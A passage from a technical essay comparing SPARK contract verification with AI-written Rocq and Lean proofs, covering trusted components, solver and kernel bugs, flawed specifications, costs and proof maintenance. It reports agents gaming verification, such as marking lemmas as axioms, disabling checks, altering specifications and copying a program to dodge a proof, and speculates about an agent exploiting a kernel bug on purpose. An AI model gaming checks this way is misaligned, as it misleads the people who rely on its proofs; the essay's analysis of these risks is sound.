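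Kobeissi calls the result a verification facade, meaning real verification that covers less than it appears to. He wrote five such programs for hax, Cryspen's tool for translating Rust into F*. In the ChaCha20 example, the code is correct, but the F* library declares bit rotation without describing what it computes. A version that rotates by the wrong amounts would therefore also pass the proof, although it would fail the test vectors. An ML-KEM example depends on the difference between debug builds, which stop on overflow, and release builds, which silently continue with a wrong number.

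Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that F* fully verified these three examples. The other two exploited a flaw in how hax translates loops, but F* failed to verify them for an unrelated reason, so they are weaker evidence. Kobeissi built all five programs to demonstrate such gaps, so they don't show how often the gaps occur in practice. He also confirmed that hax produces real proof obligations for simpler code, such as arithmetic in loops with fixed limits.

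*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code that nobody had verified, and four were in specifications and proofs.

### Enforcing a ban

The simplest defence is to reject any code that uses these features, as the SPARK benchmark track does with `pragma Assume` and `SPARK_Mode => Off`. That works for small exercises, but larger programs need exceptions, which someone has to review. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* requires peer review of every justified check and every use of `pragma Assume`. The company's coding rules also require a comment justifying each body excluded from SPARK. A script can make this review harder to avoid by rejecting any exception that isn't on a list approved by a person.

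The list also has to include axioms, such as the one Aiello needed for the sine function. An axiom is a ghost subprogram that has a contract but no body, so a search for the three features in the table won't find it. AdaCore describes axioms as nearly as risky as assumptions. The same article recommends reviewing contracts carefully and only skimming the code inside, which is reasonable if the skim includes a search for all these exceptions, because they can all appear in a body that nobody would otherwise read.

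Tests can catch some false assumptions if run-time contract checks are switched on, because the program then evaluates each `pragma Assume` and raises an exception when one is false. The assumption in Kobeissi's Ed25519 example isn't checked at run time, because hax's equivalent of `pragma Assume` compiles to nothing.

### Weak theorems and wrong definitions

A proof assistant's kernel can't judge whether a theorem is worth proving. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The test included a deliberately false step, that if $3^x = 5$ then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 45. One model wrote:

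```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes `x` a natural number, and no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Because the hypothesis is impossible, the false conclusion can be proved, as in the division example where every answer was 42. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but they also cite independent results. In one study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

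A contradictory hypothesis in Lean can be harder to notice than a contradictory precondition in SPARK, because a finished theorem may have no caller that must satisfy the hypothesis. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and reruns the same proof. If the proof still succeeds, the hypotheses are probably contradictory. The project added this check after a theorem about the zeros of certain integrals passed a review in which software translated the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics and rated it faithful. The check can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

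Added axioms are easier to catch. While developing VCG, Emergence AI found that its models learned to mark Dafny lemmas as axioms or to switch off verification for a method, and the company blocked both. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a script can reject any that a person hasn't approved. Axiom, a company that uses agents to verify cryptographic systems, relies on a separate tool to keep them from altering theorems by comparing the agent's theorem with the original statement.

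None of these checks show whether a definition has the right meaning. Succinct, which builds zero-knowledge proof systems, encountered this problem when it used Claude to formalise the 30 pages of mathematics behind its VEIL protocol. Zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude wrote the proofs largely by itself, and that he and his colleagues never caught it adding axioms or cheating in a proof. The work also exposed an error in the VEIL paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger form of secrecy than the protocol provides.

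The definitions and theorem statements caused much more trouble. Claude repeatedly swapped "for every" and "there exists", which is like confusing "for every lock there is a key that opens it" with "there is a key that opens every lock". This mistake is easy to overlook in a page of symbols. Claude also defined dishonest participants who knew less than a real attacker would at the same stage. A proof of security against such an attacker can be valid even if a stronger attacker could break the protocol.

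People found these errors by reading, over dozens of rounds of revision, and most turned up only after Claude had built a page that displayed each Lean statement beside its English version. For a full cryptographic protocol, the reviewer may have to check a thousand lines. Dalal recommends writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand next time and using the model only for the proofs.

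## Which kind of proof deserves more trust?

Relying on a proof from Rocq or Lean requires trusting much less checking software than relying on GNATprove. But faulty specifications have caused more of the known failures in AI-written verified code than faulty checkers have, and a SPARK contract is often easier to review than a theorem about machine code.

### What each proof takes for granted

The table compares a SPARK proof with a machine-code proof in Rocq, such as the ones Claude wrote for open-source libraries. GNAT2Why is the part of GNATprove that performs flow analysis and translates SPARK into WhyML.

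| What has to be right | SPARK | Machine-code proof in Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Contracts, and the types, ghost functions and axioms they use | Theorem and its definitions, including the fuzz harness |
| Step from code to logic | GNAT front end, GNAT2Why and Why3 | Model of the processor |
| Checker | Every solver whose answers count | Rocq kernel |
| Step from verified code to running code | GNAT compiler and run-time library | None, if users run the verified binary |
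| Surroundings | Contracts of C libraries and other unanalysed code | Model of Linux |

Both also need hardware that works as its makers describe. Philipp's list of assumptions also includes the random numbers that his programs take from Linux, the official test vectors, and the tests his agents wrote, which he did not audit separately. GNATprove's manual gives every assumption an identifier, so SPARK users don't have to compile such a list from scratch. NVIDIA goes through these assumptions to show that its development process satisfies each one.

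Of the components in the SPARK column, a kernel replaces only the solvers. Many Lean and Rocq proofs are about source code translated from Rust by a tool such as Aeneas. Those proofs depend on the translator and the Rust compiler, much as a SPARK proof depends on GNAT2Why and GNAT.

People can easily overstate what such a proof covers. Succinct's SP1 produces zero-knowledge proofs that a RISC-V program ran correctly, and Lean proofs cover some of the instructions it handles. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the announcement of the Lean proofs used the word "correctness", but they established only soundness, meaning that SP1 can't certify a wrong result for those instructions. The Lean proofs also assumed that Lean's kernel works, that a tool extracted the system faithfully into Lean, that the translation of the official RISC-V specification is accurate, and that the "bus" linking SP1's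 components is correct.

### Guarding GNATprove against contradictions

GNAT2Why turns the contract of a function into an axiom for the solvers. A bad contract can make that axiom contradictory:

```ada
function Half (X : Natural) return Natural with
  Post => Half'Result = X - Half'Result;
```

The postcondition requires two equal halves, which is impossible for an odd number. As an axiom it reads:

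$$\forall X \ge 0.\quad \mathrm{half}(X) = X - \mathrm{half}(X)$$

If a solver substitutes 3 into the axiom, it derives that some whole number equals 3 minus itself. No such number exists, so the solver has a contradiction, from which it can prove anything. GNATprove would warn the programmer that it couldn't prove the body of `Half`, but the same axiom could let false checks pass in unrelated subprograms.

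AdaCore's *SPARK Architecture, Quality Assurance and Maturity* describes several defences. By default, GNATprove "sandboxes" these axioms, so they apply only where the program calls the function, and only to that call's arguments. A call to `Half (3)` can still make the calling subprogram's proof unsound, but subprograms that never call `Half` are unaffected. GNATprove also generates no axiom for a function that might not return, because the function's postcondition could be `False`, and an axiom asserting `False` would make everything provable.

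Other axioms describe Ada's data types, such as floating-point numbers and strings of bits. For the basic theories, the developers define the objects concretely in Coq and prove each axiom as a theorem about them. If Coq's logic is consistent, those axioms can't contradict one another.

Users can add a check with the switch `--proof-warnings=on`, which makes GNATprove look for branches that the solvers can prove unreachable. Contradictory assumptions make ordinary code look unreachable, so a warning about a branch that clearly runs suggests that the assumptions contradict each other. Researchers call this a smoke detector. It works like the `pragma Assert (False)` trick, but the programmer doesn't have to choose where to put the assertion.

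The evidence for the rest of the translation is mostly testing. SPARK's main suite of 3,600 tests covers more than 95% of the statements in GNAT2Why, but a statement covered by a test can still mistranslate an Ada program that nobody tried. AdaCore expects some soundness bugs to get through. Each release includes a file of known problems, which tags any bug that could hide a real error in a program and explains how to check whether a project might be affected. Proof assistants would benefit from similar disclosure about the tools around their kernels.

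Academics have started to replace some of this testing with proof. In *A Formalization of Core Why3 in Coq*, Cohen and Johnson-Freyd formalise the core of Why3 as a step towards showing that tools built on it, including GNATprove, are correct. Their work doesn't cover GNAT2Why's treatment of Ada, which would need a separate proof.

### Wrong answers from solvers

SMT solvers are large programs written for speed, and they sometimes give wrong answers. In 2020 Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su tested Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, by merging pairs of formulas so that the correct answer for the combined formula was known in advance. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs, including 29 soundness bugs. The developers soon fixed most of the 45.

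Those numbers overstate the danger to SPARK users. If a solver wrongly finds values that violate an obligation, a correct program stays unproved, which is annoying but safe. A bad program gets through only if the solver wrongly reports that no such values exist. Some of the bugs involved text strings, which matter little for SPARK, but others involved arithmetic, which matters a great deal. AdaCore tests new solver versions with SPARK before adopting them.

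The way GNATprove combines solvers does increase the risk. Philipp used four (Alt-Ergo, Colibri, cvc5 and Z3), and GNATprove needs only one of them to prove a check, so a bug in any of the four could let a false obligation pass. Lean users can do the reverse and require several kernels to accept the same proof. Suppose that each of three checkers has a chance $p$ of wrongly accepting a particular false statement, independently of the others. The chance of a wrong result is then:

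$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{one acceptance is enough:}\quad & 1-(1-p)^3 \approx 3p \\
\text{all three must accept:}\quad & p^3
\end{aligned}
$$

If $p$ is one in a million, those probabilities are three in a million and one in $10^{18}$. The second figure is far too optimistic, because programmers who write kernels work from the same description of the logic and can share a misunderstanding, but the true probability is still lower than the first. A SPARK team could run the solvers separately and look harder at checks that only one of them can prove. There would be quite a few of these, since the solvers have different strengths.

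AI agents somewhat increase the risk from solver bugs. A person runs into such a bug by accident, but an agent that keeps rewriting wrong code until every check passes will stop as soon as a solver wrongly accepts the code.

### Certificates

A solver could justify its answer with a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small program can check. CVC4 can produce certificates, and a translator turns them into Coq proofs. Certificates can be very large, particularly when the solver has rewritten a formula many times, and checking them takes extra time. Engineers can instead write the solver in Coq and prove it sound once, so that its individual answers need no certificate.

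GNATprove accepts the solver's answer without a certificate. Requiring one would remove the solvers from SPARK's trusted base. A team can already avoid relying on a solver for a single obligation by proving it in a proof assistant, as Philipp's agent did twice with Isabelle. Either way, the team must still trust the translation from program to formula. If GNAT2Why produced the wrong formula, a proof in Isabelle wouldn't show that the program meets its contract.

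Users of a proof assistant should also check how a "proved" result was established. AdaCore gives the example of a SPARK lemma stating that 15,486,209 is prime. The programmer can prove it in Coq or mark the unproved check as justified. Code that calls the lemma can use the fact in either case, but in the second case the fact depends on a person's judgment.

### Wrong answers from kernels

The proof checkers that people use are small programs, as Kleppmann says, but his claim that they are verified is only partly true. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. The researchers built a checker and proved it correct in Coq, but it left out some features of Coq's own checker, such as modules.

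One of the old bugs was in a fast evaluator in Coq's kernel. Coq lets a user define a type by listing its possible forms, such as the days of the week. The evaluator mixed up some forms if a type had more than about 255 of them, so a user could prove that two different things were equal, and from that prove `False`. Nobody verifying a JSON library would do this by accident, but an agent under pressure to get a proof accepted might do it on purpose if it knew of such a bug. Every theorem it "proved" that way would look normal.

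The rates of one critical bug a year and 29 in four months aren't comparable, because the second, for Z3 and CVC4, comes from a campaign that set out to find bugs. Kernels' small size is a better reason to trust them. One person can audit a kernel, and other programmers can rewrite it from scratch, as they have done for Lean with nanoda and Lean4Lean. Writing a second Z3 that proves the same formulas would take much more work.

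### The compiler gap

Philipp's proofs are about SPARK source code, but his programs run as machine code produced by GNAT, an unverified compiler in the GCC family. A compiler bug could break a program even if its proof is correct. By 2011, researchers at the University of Utah had found and reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers, including GCC, by compiling random programs. There is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, CompCert, but it doesn't compile Ada.

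Two things reduce the gap for SPARK. First, GNATprove and the compiler share a front end, the part that reads the source and works out what each name refers to. If it misreads a line, the proof and the program will often be wrong in the same way, so the proof still applies to the code that runs. Second, tests run on compiled code, so Philipp's known-answer and interoperability tests would catch a compiler bug that affected their inputs.

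A machine-code proof avoids the gap only for the verified binary, and most people run a different one. Claude's proofs cover RISC-V programs that include musl, a small C library. In a passage that Leip quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger C library that programs load separately. To apply the result to their own copy, those users have to assume that a different compiler and C library behave equivalently.

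The C library function `strcmp`, which compares two strings, has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, including four jumps. The glibc version that Leip's team had to reason about has 316, including 45 jumps. Before a simple program reaches its own code, glibc on x86 tends to run about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V.

Leip's team directly verifies x86 programs with glibc, which brings the proof closer to what people use. But glibc picks a version of `strcmp` to suit the processor, so the same file can run different code on two computers. The team's theorem therefore assumes the exact processor of its development machine.

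### Is the model of the machine right?

A machine-code proof replaces trust in a compiler with trust in a description of the processor. For example, RISC-V has an instruction called ADDW that adds two 32-bit numbers and puts the result in a 64-bit register. It fills the upper half of the register with copies of the result's top bit, so that negative numbers stay negative. Suppose that a model fills the upper half with zeros instead:

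$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Processor:}\quad & \mathrm{ADDW}(2147483647,\ 1) = -2147483648 \\
\text{Model:}\quad & \mathrm{ADDW}(2147483647,\ 1) = +2147483648
\end{aligned}
$$

Claude could then prove that a sum is never negative, and the kernel would accept the proof, even though the sum could be negative on a real chip. The kernel can't detect this mismatch because it has no access to a chip.

Testing is good at finding this kind of mistake. An engineer can run the same instruction on the model and on real hardware and compare the results. With random inputs, about half of sums have the top bit set, so a few tests would expose the faulty ADDW. Tolmach and Klaus note more generally that a formal model can also serve as an executable reference for fuzzing. The CPython project used a similar comparison to check the functions that Claude copied into Lean.

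The best-tested RISC-V model is written in Sail, a language for describing processors. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, has adopted the model, and it has booted Linux as a simulator. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, build on it to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, with AI agents. Their proof framework covers page tables, interrupts, devices that write to memory directly, and power failures. A program proof normally has to assume that the operating system works, but here the agents verify the operating system itself. This requires a much more detailed hardware model, and someone has to be confident in all of it. Kraken, an x64 model in Lean that the Lean project describes, covers far less. It is intended for sequential programs that compute with common registers and memory.

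Researchers have also begun using AI to help write the models. Leip's team used frontier AI models, with expert guidance, to build its x86 framework in Lean, starting in mid-September 2026 and publishing a first version at the end of October. An AI-written model needs more care than an AI-written proof, because the kernel rejects bad proofs but doesn't check whether the model is accurate.

Operating systems are harder to test than instructions because their rare responses matter most. Linux seldom refuses a program's request for memory, so a test that runs a program a thousand times may never trigger a refusal. Leip's theorem assumes that the kernel grants these requests and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Those are reasonable simplifications for a first result, but a server under attack may well run out of memory.

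The same theorem describes how every run that reaches the program's `main` function must end, but allows a run to get stuck or crash in glibc's start-up code. If a modelling error made every run get stuck during start-up, the claim about what happens after `main` would be true only because no run reached `main`. A single successful run of the program in the model would rule that out.

### Does a long proof deserve less trust?

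Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but this is all it has to establish:

$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}.\quad a,b,c > 0 \,\wedge\, n > 2 \;\to\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm that this is Fermat's claim. Reading the proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days, and a tired reader would check it far less reliably than the kernel. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even longer, at 17.4 million lines, and passed six checkers.

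A better reason to worry, from the same article, is that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files accompanying OpenAI's mathematics papers (13%) did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. Reading the proofs more closely would not have helped, because the error was in the statements they proved.

The objection that nobody can read 630,000 lines of Rocq about a JSON library is weak, and it rests on an unfair comparison. A SPARK contract corresponds to the theorem in Rocq, and the long Rocq proof corresponds to the solvers' search, which GNATprove doesn't show to the user. If people distrust a proof because nobody has read it, they should distrust the solvers' reasoning more, since there is usually no complete proof to read.

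Longer proofs do have some drawbacks. They use more of the kernel's features, so they are more likely to trigger a bug in it, and they take more computing power to check, so fewer outsiders will check them. Both are reasons to check the proof with a second kernel rather than to read it.

### A small kernel or a readable interface?

De Moura's case for a small kernel is strongest when AI writes the proofs, because the kernel checks whatever an unreliable agent produces. Lean's newer automation, which works without translating goals into a simpler logic, also produces ordinary Lean proofs for the kernel to check. Its developers can therefore make it as complicated as they like without adding to what users must trust.

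This is slower. The Lean project acknowledges that generating proof obligations, as Why3 does for SPARK, has not scaled so far when done inside a proof assistant. Adam Chlipala's group documented the problem in Rocq, and Lean has it too.

The case for SPARK starts from the fact that somebody still has to read the statement. The strength of that case depends on which theorem the contract is up against. For a binary search written in Lean, the statement could be:

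```lean
theorem search_correct (t : Array Int) (key : Int) (h : Sorted t) :
  match search t key with
  | none   => key ∉ t
  | some i => t[i]? = some key
```

This is as short as the SPARK contract for `Search` and means almost the same thing. An engineer who reads Lean would find it no harder to review.

A full specification of the same search in machine code is a different matter. It has to describe where the table is in memory, for example:

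$$\forall k < n.\quad \mathrm{word}(mem,\ p + 4k) = T_k$$

This means the $n$ entries of the table start at address $p$ and take up four bytes each. The theorem also has to specify which registers hold the inputs and the result, and which parts of memory the search may change. A reviewer who misses a mistake in one of those details may accept a theorem about the wrong table. The SPARK contract omits these details because the compiler handles them, so SPARK users have a shorter statement to review but must also trust the compiler.

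Fuzz harnesses avoid most of the problem. A harness is a few lines of C, and the rest of the theorem is the same for every library. As Leip points out, the processor model and the kernel need to be checked only once, and many proofs can then rely on them. A C programmer can review a harness as easily as an Ada programmer can review a contract, although the harness usually covers much less of the library.

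Some specifications take a lot of work to review in any language. Axiom had to compare the Lean specification for a proof about SHA-256 with the published standard, including the round constants and rotation amounts. A SPARK ghost model would need the same comparison.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field, but the label "formally verified" gives him little confidence in a system because people use it to mean so many different things. With either method, a supplier could help by publishing the exact statement that was proved alongside its assumptions.

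Researchers could test whether contracts make mistakes easier to spot by writing the same specifications as SPARK contracts and as Lean theorems, planting errors such as `and` for `or`, and counting how many of the errors engineers find in an hour. The choice of engineers would affect the result, because Ada programmers already know most of the notation in a SPARK contract, while Python programmers would have to learn either notation before they could review it.

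## Is the contract route cheaper?

For new code, contracts are probably cheaper, because a solver finds reasoning that a model would otherwise have to spend tokens writing out. But no published study seems to have compared the costs of having one agent build the same program with SPARK and with a proof assistant. There is also no agreed unit for measuring verification effort. *Please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers tool calls, running time and lines of code before choosing tokens as a proxy. Its author says estimates for proofs written by people have long relied on anecdotes and rough calculations with very wide margins of error.

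The two methods spend money in different places:

| Cost | SPARK contracts | Model-written proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Writing contracts and reviewing them | Writing and reviewing a theorem, or reusing a fuzz harness |
| Annotations or proof text | Invariants, assertions, ghost code | Lemmas and every step that no tactic can find |
| Model tokens | About 50 euros per module | From about 1 cent to $14 per proof in benchmarks |
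| Solver or checker time | Hours for a full run on a large collection | A few minutes per short theorem, including the model's time |
| Human supervision | About five hours per module | None for many single lemmas, a lot for whole programs |
| Rewriting | Necessary for existing C or C++ | Unnecessary for machine-code proofs |
| Upkeep | Rerunning the solvers and repairing what fails | Repairing proofs, or proving each new binary |

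### Sixteen hours and 150 euros

The SPARK figures for tokens and supervision come from Philipp, who recorded the effort for three modules: ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype. Together, the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model usage fees.

His claim of a 40-fold saving rests on FrodoKEM alone. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable implementation and a proof that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours. Philipp then lowers the ratio to 20 by counting review and the work of building the skill, which implies a total of about 12 hours:

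$$\frac{240}{6} = 40 \qquad\qquad \frac{240}{12} = 20$$

He doesn't say how the extra six hours divide between review and building the skill. A team builds a skill once but reviews every module, so if most of the extra time went into the skill, the ratio for later modules would move back towards 40.

Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only". An experienced developer who worked twice as fast as the junior one would lower the ratio to between 10 and 20. The junior developer wrote both the code and the proof, so the ratio includes the time agents save on ordinary programming, which a team would save in any language.

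Most of the remaining cost is human supervision. At an assumed 100 euros an hour, supervising the three modules cost 1,600 euros, and tokens made up only 9% of the combined cost. That total excludes the computer that ran GNATprove and the licence for SPARK Pro, the commercial edition that Philipp used. Rocq, Lean and a community edition of GNATprove are free.

### What proofs cost before and after language models

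The usual baseline for proof assistants is seL4, an operating-system kernel. Its developers spent about two person-years building it and 20 verifying it, according to Lim and colleagues. Kleppmann calculates that the verification took half a person-day per line of C. If a year of an expert's time costs $150,000, the proof cost $3 million, or about $345 per line.

Verifying cryptography also took a lot of work. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022) reports that Galois engineers with long experience of proofs needed about nine person-months to verify two algorithms, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384, in Amazon's LibCrypto library. The code was highly optimised, which makes a proof harder. Philipp's agents verified algorithms from the same two families, but they could choose code that suited the prover.

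Language models have reduced the human effort here too. Sergey's proof about the Move borrow checker went four or five times faster than estimated for work without AI, and the compiler researcher's Rocq proof probably went at least 15 times faster than by hand.

These ratios don't show which method takes less work, because each one compares work with and without AI within a single method. If a module took six weeks by hand in SPARK and 40 weeks in Lean, and agents cut both to one week, Lean would have by far the larger saving even though both methods would then take the same time.

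Language models can prove single lemmas with no human work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent called Aria proved every lemma it was given from an expert-written Coq library, with up to 30 attempts at each and no person involved. However, people had already decided what those lemmas should be and written the definitions they use.

### The price of one theorem

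In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of proofs written by language models. They picked 100 theorems at random from open-source Rocq projects, deleted the proofs, and asked agents to write new ones within 30 minutes. Most of the theorems were fairly easy. For 89 of them, the original human proof had 30 steps or fewer.

The researchers' own agent, RAIN, spent 1.4 cents per attempt with a cheap model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and 52 cents with GPT-5.4. These averages cover theorems that both RAIN and a rival agent could prove. Set beside figures from other studies, they give a rough scale:

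| Task | Model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short Rocq theorem | DeepSeek-v4-flash | $0.014 |
| Short Rocq theorem | GPT-5.4 | $0.52 |
| Proof from a Lean software project | Claude Opus 5 | $1.35 |
| Verus proof, with the lemmas already stated | Claude Opus 4.5 | $13.65 |
| SPARK module, including code and contracts | GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 | €50, plus five hours of supervision |

A few theorems account for much of RAIN's token use. With DeepSeek, it used a median of 403,000 tokens per theorem but a mean of 3.05 million. An earlier system, ReCent-Prover, had a reported success rate of 69% on a similar sample, using about 67,000 tokens per theorem. RAIN reached 91% but used about 46 times as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues warn that the token counts are only loosely comparable, because the systems used different models and ReCent-Prover's count excludes the tokens used to prepare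 its database.

Three million tokens can cost only a cent or two because an agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, and providers charge very little for the part they have already processed. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of cost unless a study separates new tokens from repeated ones.

Better tools also save money. When Rocq rejects a proof from the command line, it reports the first error but usually not the goal at that point. RAIN adds the goal and the available assumptions, and temporarily skips the broken part to look for later errors. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent cost 26% less and finished 31% sooner with both kinds of feedback than with neither.

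### How much might the 180 million lines have cost?

Claude Opus 5's list price is $25 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. If a line of Rocq takes about ten tokens and Claude wrote every line itself, writing out a 600,000-line machine-code proof once would cost roughly $150. All 180 million lines for the 123 libraries would cost roughly $45,000.

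The real cost was almost certainly much higher, because agents spend most of their tokens on failed attempts, error messages and reading code. In the RAIN experiment, finding a proof of a few hundred tokens typically took several hundred thousand tokens. Even with repeated text billed at a low price, the search costs far more than the finished proof. Lim and colleagues list reducing the token cost first among the improvements that would make such proofs routine.

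They also list reusing proofs for code that several libraries share, and this could save a great deal. About nine tenths of the cJSON proof concerned code outside cJSON. If the same were true of all 239 entry points, and Claude could prove that common part once, the total would fall from 180 million lines to about 19 million:

$$\underbrace{0.9 \times 750{,}000}_{\text{shared part, once}} + \underbrace{239 \times 0.1 \times 750{,}000}_{\text{library-specific parts}} \approx 19\text{ million}$$

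Here 750,000 is the average proof length. The saving would be smaller in practice because libraries call different functions and the linker puts shared code at different addresses in each program. A lemma would have to hold at any address before another proof could use it.

SPARK's contracts allow this kind of reuse, and SPARK users save even more work on the C library because they don't prove it.

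### Why one figure can't be divided by the other

Philipp's SSH code has 1,190 proof obligations. If the code accounted for a third of the 150 euros, each obligation cost about 4 cents. As a rough comparison, that is more than a Rocq theorem costs with DeepSeek and much less than one costs with GPT-5.4.

This comparison is worthless, because a SPARK obligation and a Rocq theorem have little in common. Many SPARK obligations state only that one index is in range or that one sum does not overflow, and a solver proves them in a fraction of a second. A theorem in a Rocq project is usually a statement that someone thought worth naming. The 4 cents also includes the cost of writing the program.

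Price per line of code is no better as a comparison, because the tasks were different. Philipp's agents wrote new source code and could change it whenever a proof got stuck, for example by narrowing a type. Claude had to work with existing compiled libraries largely as they were, and also prove facts about the C library.

The two projects differ more in the programs they verified than in the properties they proved, since both mostly proved that code can't crash. But Claude's proofs cover only the calls in each fuzz harness. A fair comparison would have to add the cost of covering the rest of each library, which nobody yet knows.

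The cost of the SPARK route would also have to include rewriting the library. According to OpenNET, the main advantage of working with compiled programs is that they don't need to be rewritten. Aiello's notes server and drone service, which both replaced working programs, each took at least a week or two of part-time work. In an afternoon, an agent could probably rewrite the 391 lines of cJSON that Claude's proof covers. OpenSSL is far larger, and a team that rewrote it would also have to test the new version against the old one and persuade users to switch.

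The RISC-V figures may not carry over to the computers most people use. Leip, whose team verifies x86 programs, distinguishes costs that recur with every program from costs shared by many proofs, such as the checker and the model of the processor. His team is now paying the shared costs, but the complexity of x86 and glibc will also make each proof more expensive.

### Writing only the specification

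Spiwack (2026), an engineer at the software consultancy Tweag, tested how much work remains when a model writes everything except the specification. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, he describes using Rocq to build a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula of true-or-false variables can be satisfied. He wrote the specifications and a few types, and an agent wrote the code and the proofs. He has a doctorate in the subject, so he was better prepared than most programmers.

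The project was considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand. But Spiwack thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program by hand without a proof. One reason was the specification. It is easy to state what a SAT solver should return, but the proof also needed a roughly 50-line invariant for the solver's internal state. When he left out parts of the invariant, the agent would spend a long time trying to prove something false, he would correct it, and the cycle would start again.

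The second reason was that he still had to review the code to see whether the algorithm was sensible, because a specification for the result doesn't settle which algorithm the program uses. The agent sometimes made a function worse to make a proof easier. It also changed specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms, and once it copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct.

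Spiwack usually exhausted a week's token allowance in under two days, and once by the middle of an afternoon. He doesn't know how many tokens the allowance contained, but he guesses that the proofs took about 100 times as many to generate as the program. For seL4, the proof took ten times as much labour as the program. If his guess is typical, models have reduced the work of writing programs more than the work of writing proofs.

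SPARK would have removed only some of this work. The SAT solver's internal state would still have needed much the same invariant, and Spiwack would still have had to review the same algorithm. SPARK would have reduced the work on the proof file, which grew to more than 7,000 lines that he admits he doesn't understand. GNATprove's provers might have found many of the proof steps, but the agent would probably have needed a good deal of ghost code because a SAT solver's data structures are complicated.

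Consistent with this, Spiwack argues that special-purpose automation is almost always faster and cheaper than a language model, and that an agent works best when it has many such tools to call. This applies equally to an agent that uses GNATprove and one that uses Lean's `omega` or Isabelle's Sledgehammer. Spiwack also concludes that formal proofs don't replace programming skill. He acknowledges a commercial interest in that conclusion, because his employer sells engineering services, but it fits what happened in his project.

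### Waiting for GNATprove

Using solvers saves tokens but takes time. A full GNATprove run on Philipp's collection takes hours, and he found that this part of the loop stayed constant whichever model he used.

Most of those hours probably go to a minority of hard obligations, to failed attempts by one solver before another succeeds, and to translating the program. Easy obligations take little time. Those in Marché's binary search took an average of 0.032 seconds each, and at that rate all 49,280 obligations in the collection would take about 26 minutes, even if they were proved one after another.

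Proof obligations that none of the three solvers can prove take the longest to check. Twenty of them can take an hour at proof level 4 on a single processor core. An agent that is still repairing its code will have many such failures, and it waits for them again after every change. It can shorten the wait by checking only the subprogram it has just edited, or by running several solvers at once on a larger machine.

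The wait costs little money. If a suitable server rents for 2 euros an hour, a five-hour run costs 10 euros. The model uses no tokens during the run, and the supervisor can do something else. The delay matters more to a team that wants every change verified before it is merged, because its programmers then have to wait for the run to finish.

### Keeping the proofs working

A program changes for years after its first proof, so keeping it verified can take more work than verifying it the first time. These changes break automated SPARK proofs and proofs written by language models in different ways.

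A solver-based proof can fail when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a solver needs 4.6 seconds to prove an obligation and the limit is five. A programmer adds a ghost function elsewhere in the package, which gives the solver a few more facts. The solver tries those first and now needs 5.3 seconds, so the obligation is left unproved even though the code is still correct. A new version of the solver can have the same effect on many obligations at once.

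De Moura started Lean in 2013 partly because of this problem. His solver Z3 had helped Microsoft find thousands of bugs, but according to the Lean project, proofs about whole programs were too brittle because minor edits to the code broke them. Lean's developers have an obvious reason to stress this weakness, and their experience was with tools other than GNATprove. GNATprove's modular proofs and use of several solvers limit this breakage. There is little evidence on how often SPARK proofs break after an upgrade, beyond the one-hour repair of Ochem's old proof.

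A proof in Rocq or Lean doesn't depend on a lucky search in the same way, so the same version of the checker will accept it again on a slow computer or a fast one. But it spells out far more detail, any of which an edit can invalidate. Changing one data type can break dozens of proofs that mention it. Spiwack considers this one of the largest burdens of formal proof, and found that his agent handled it well, carrying each change through the proofs and adding missing lemmas in other files. He also cites a port of a verified garbage collector from one version of F* to another, which was still laborious with agents but took much less work than a manual port would have.

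Machine-code proofs need the most upkeep because each theorem is about one particular binary. Claude already had to write a new proof whenever it patched a library, and every release and compiler upgrade would also require one, even if the source code hadn't changed. A library with monthly releases would need 12 proofs a year for each harness. Parts of the old proof should carry over, and an agent could do the repairs, but the published results don't show how much a second proof costs. SPARK proofs are about source code, so a compiler upgrade doesn't affect them unless it also brings new solvers.

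### What happens if tokens get cheaper?

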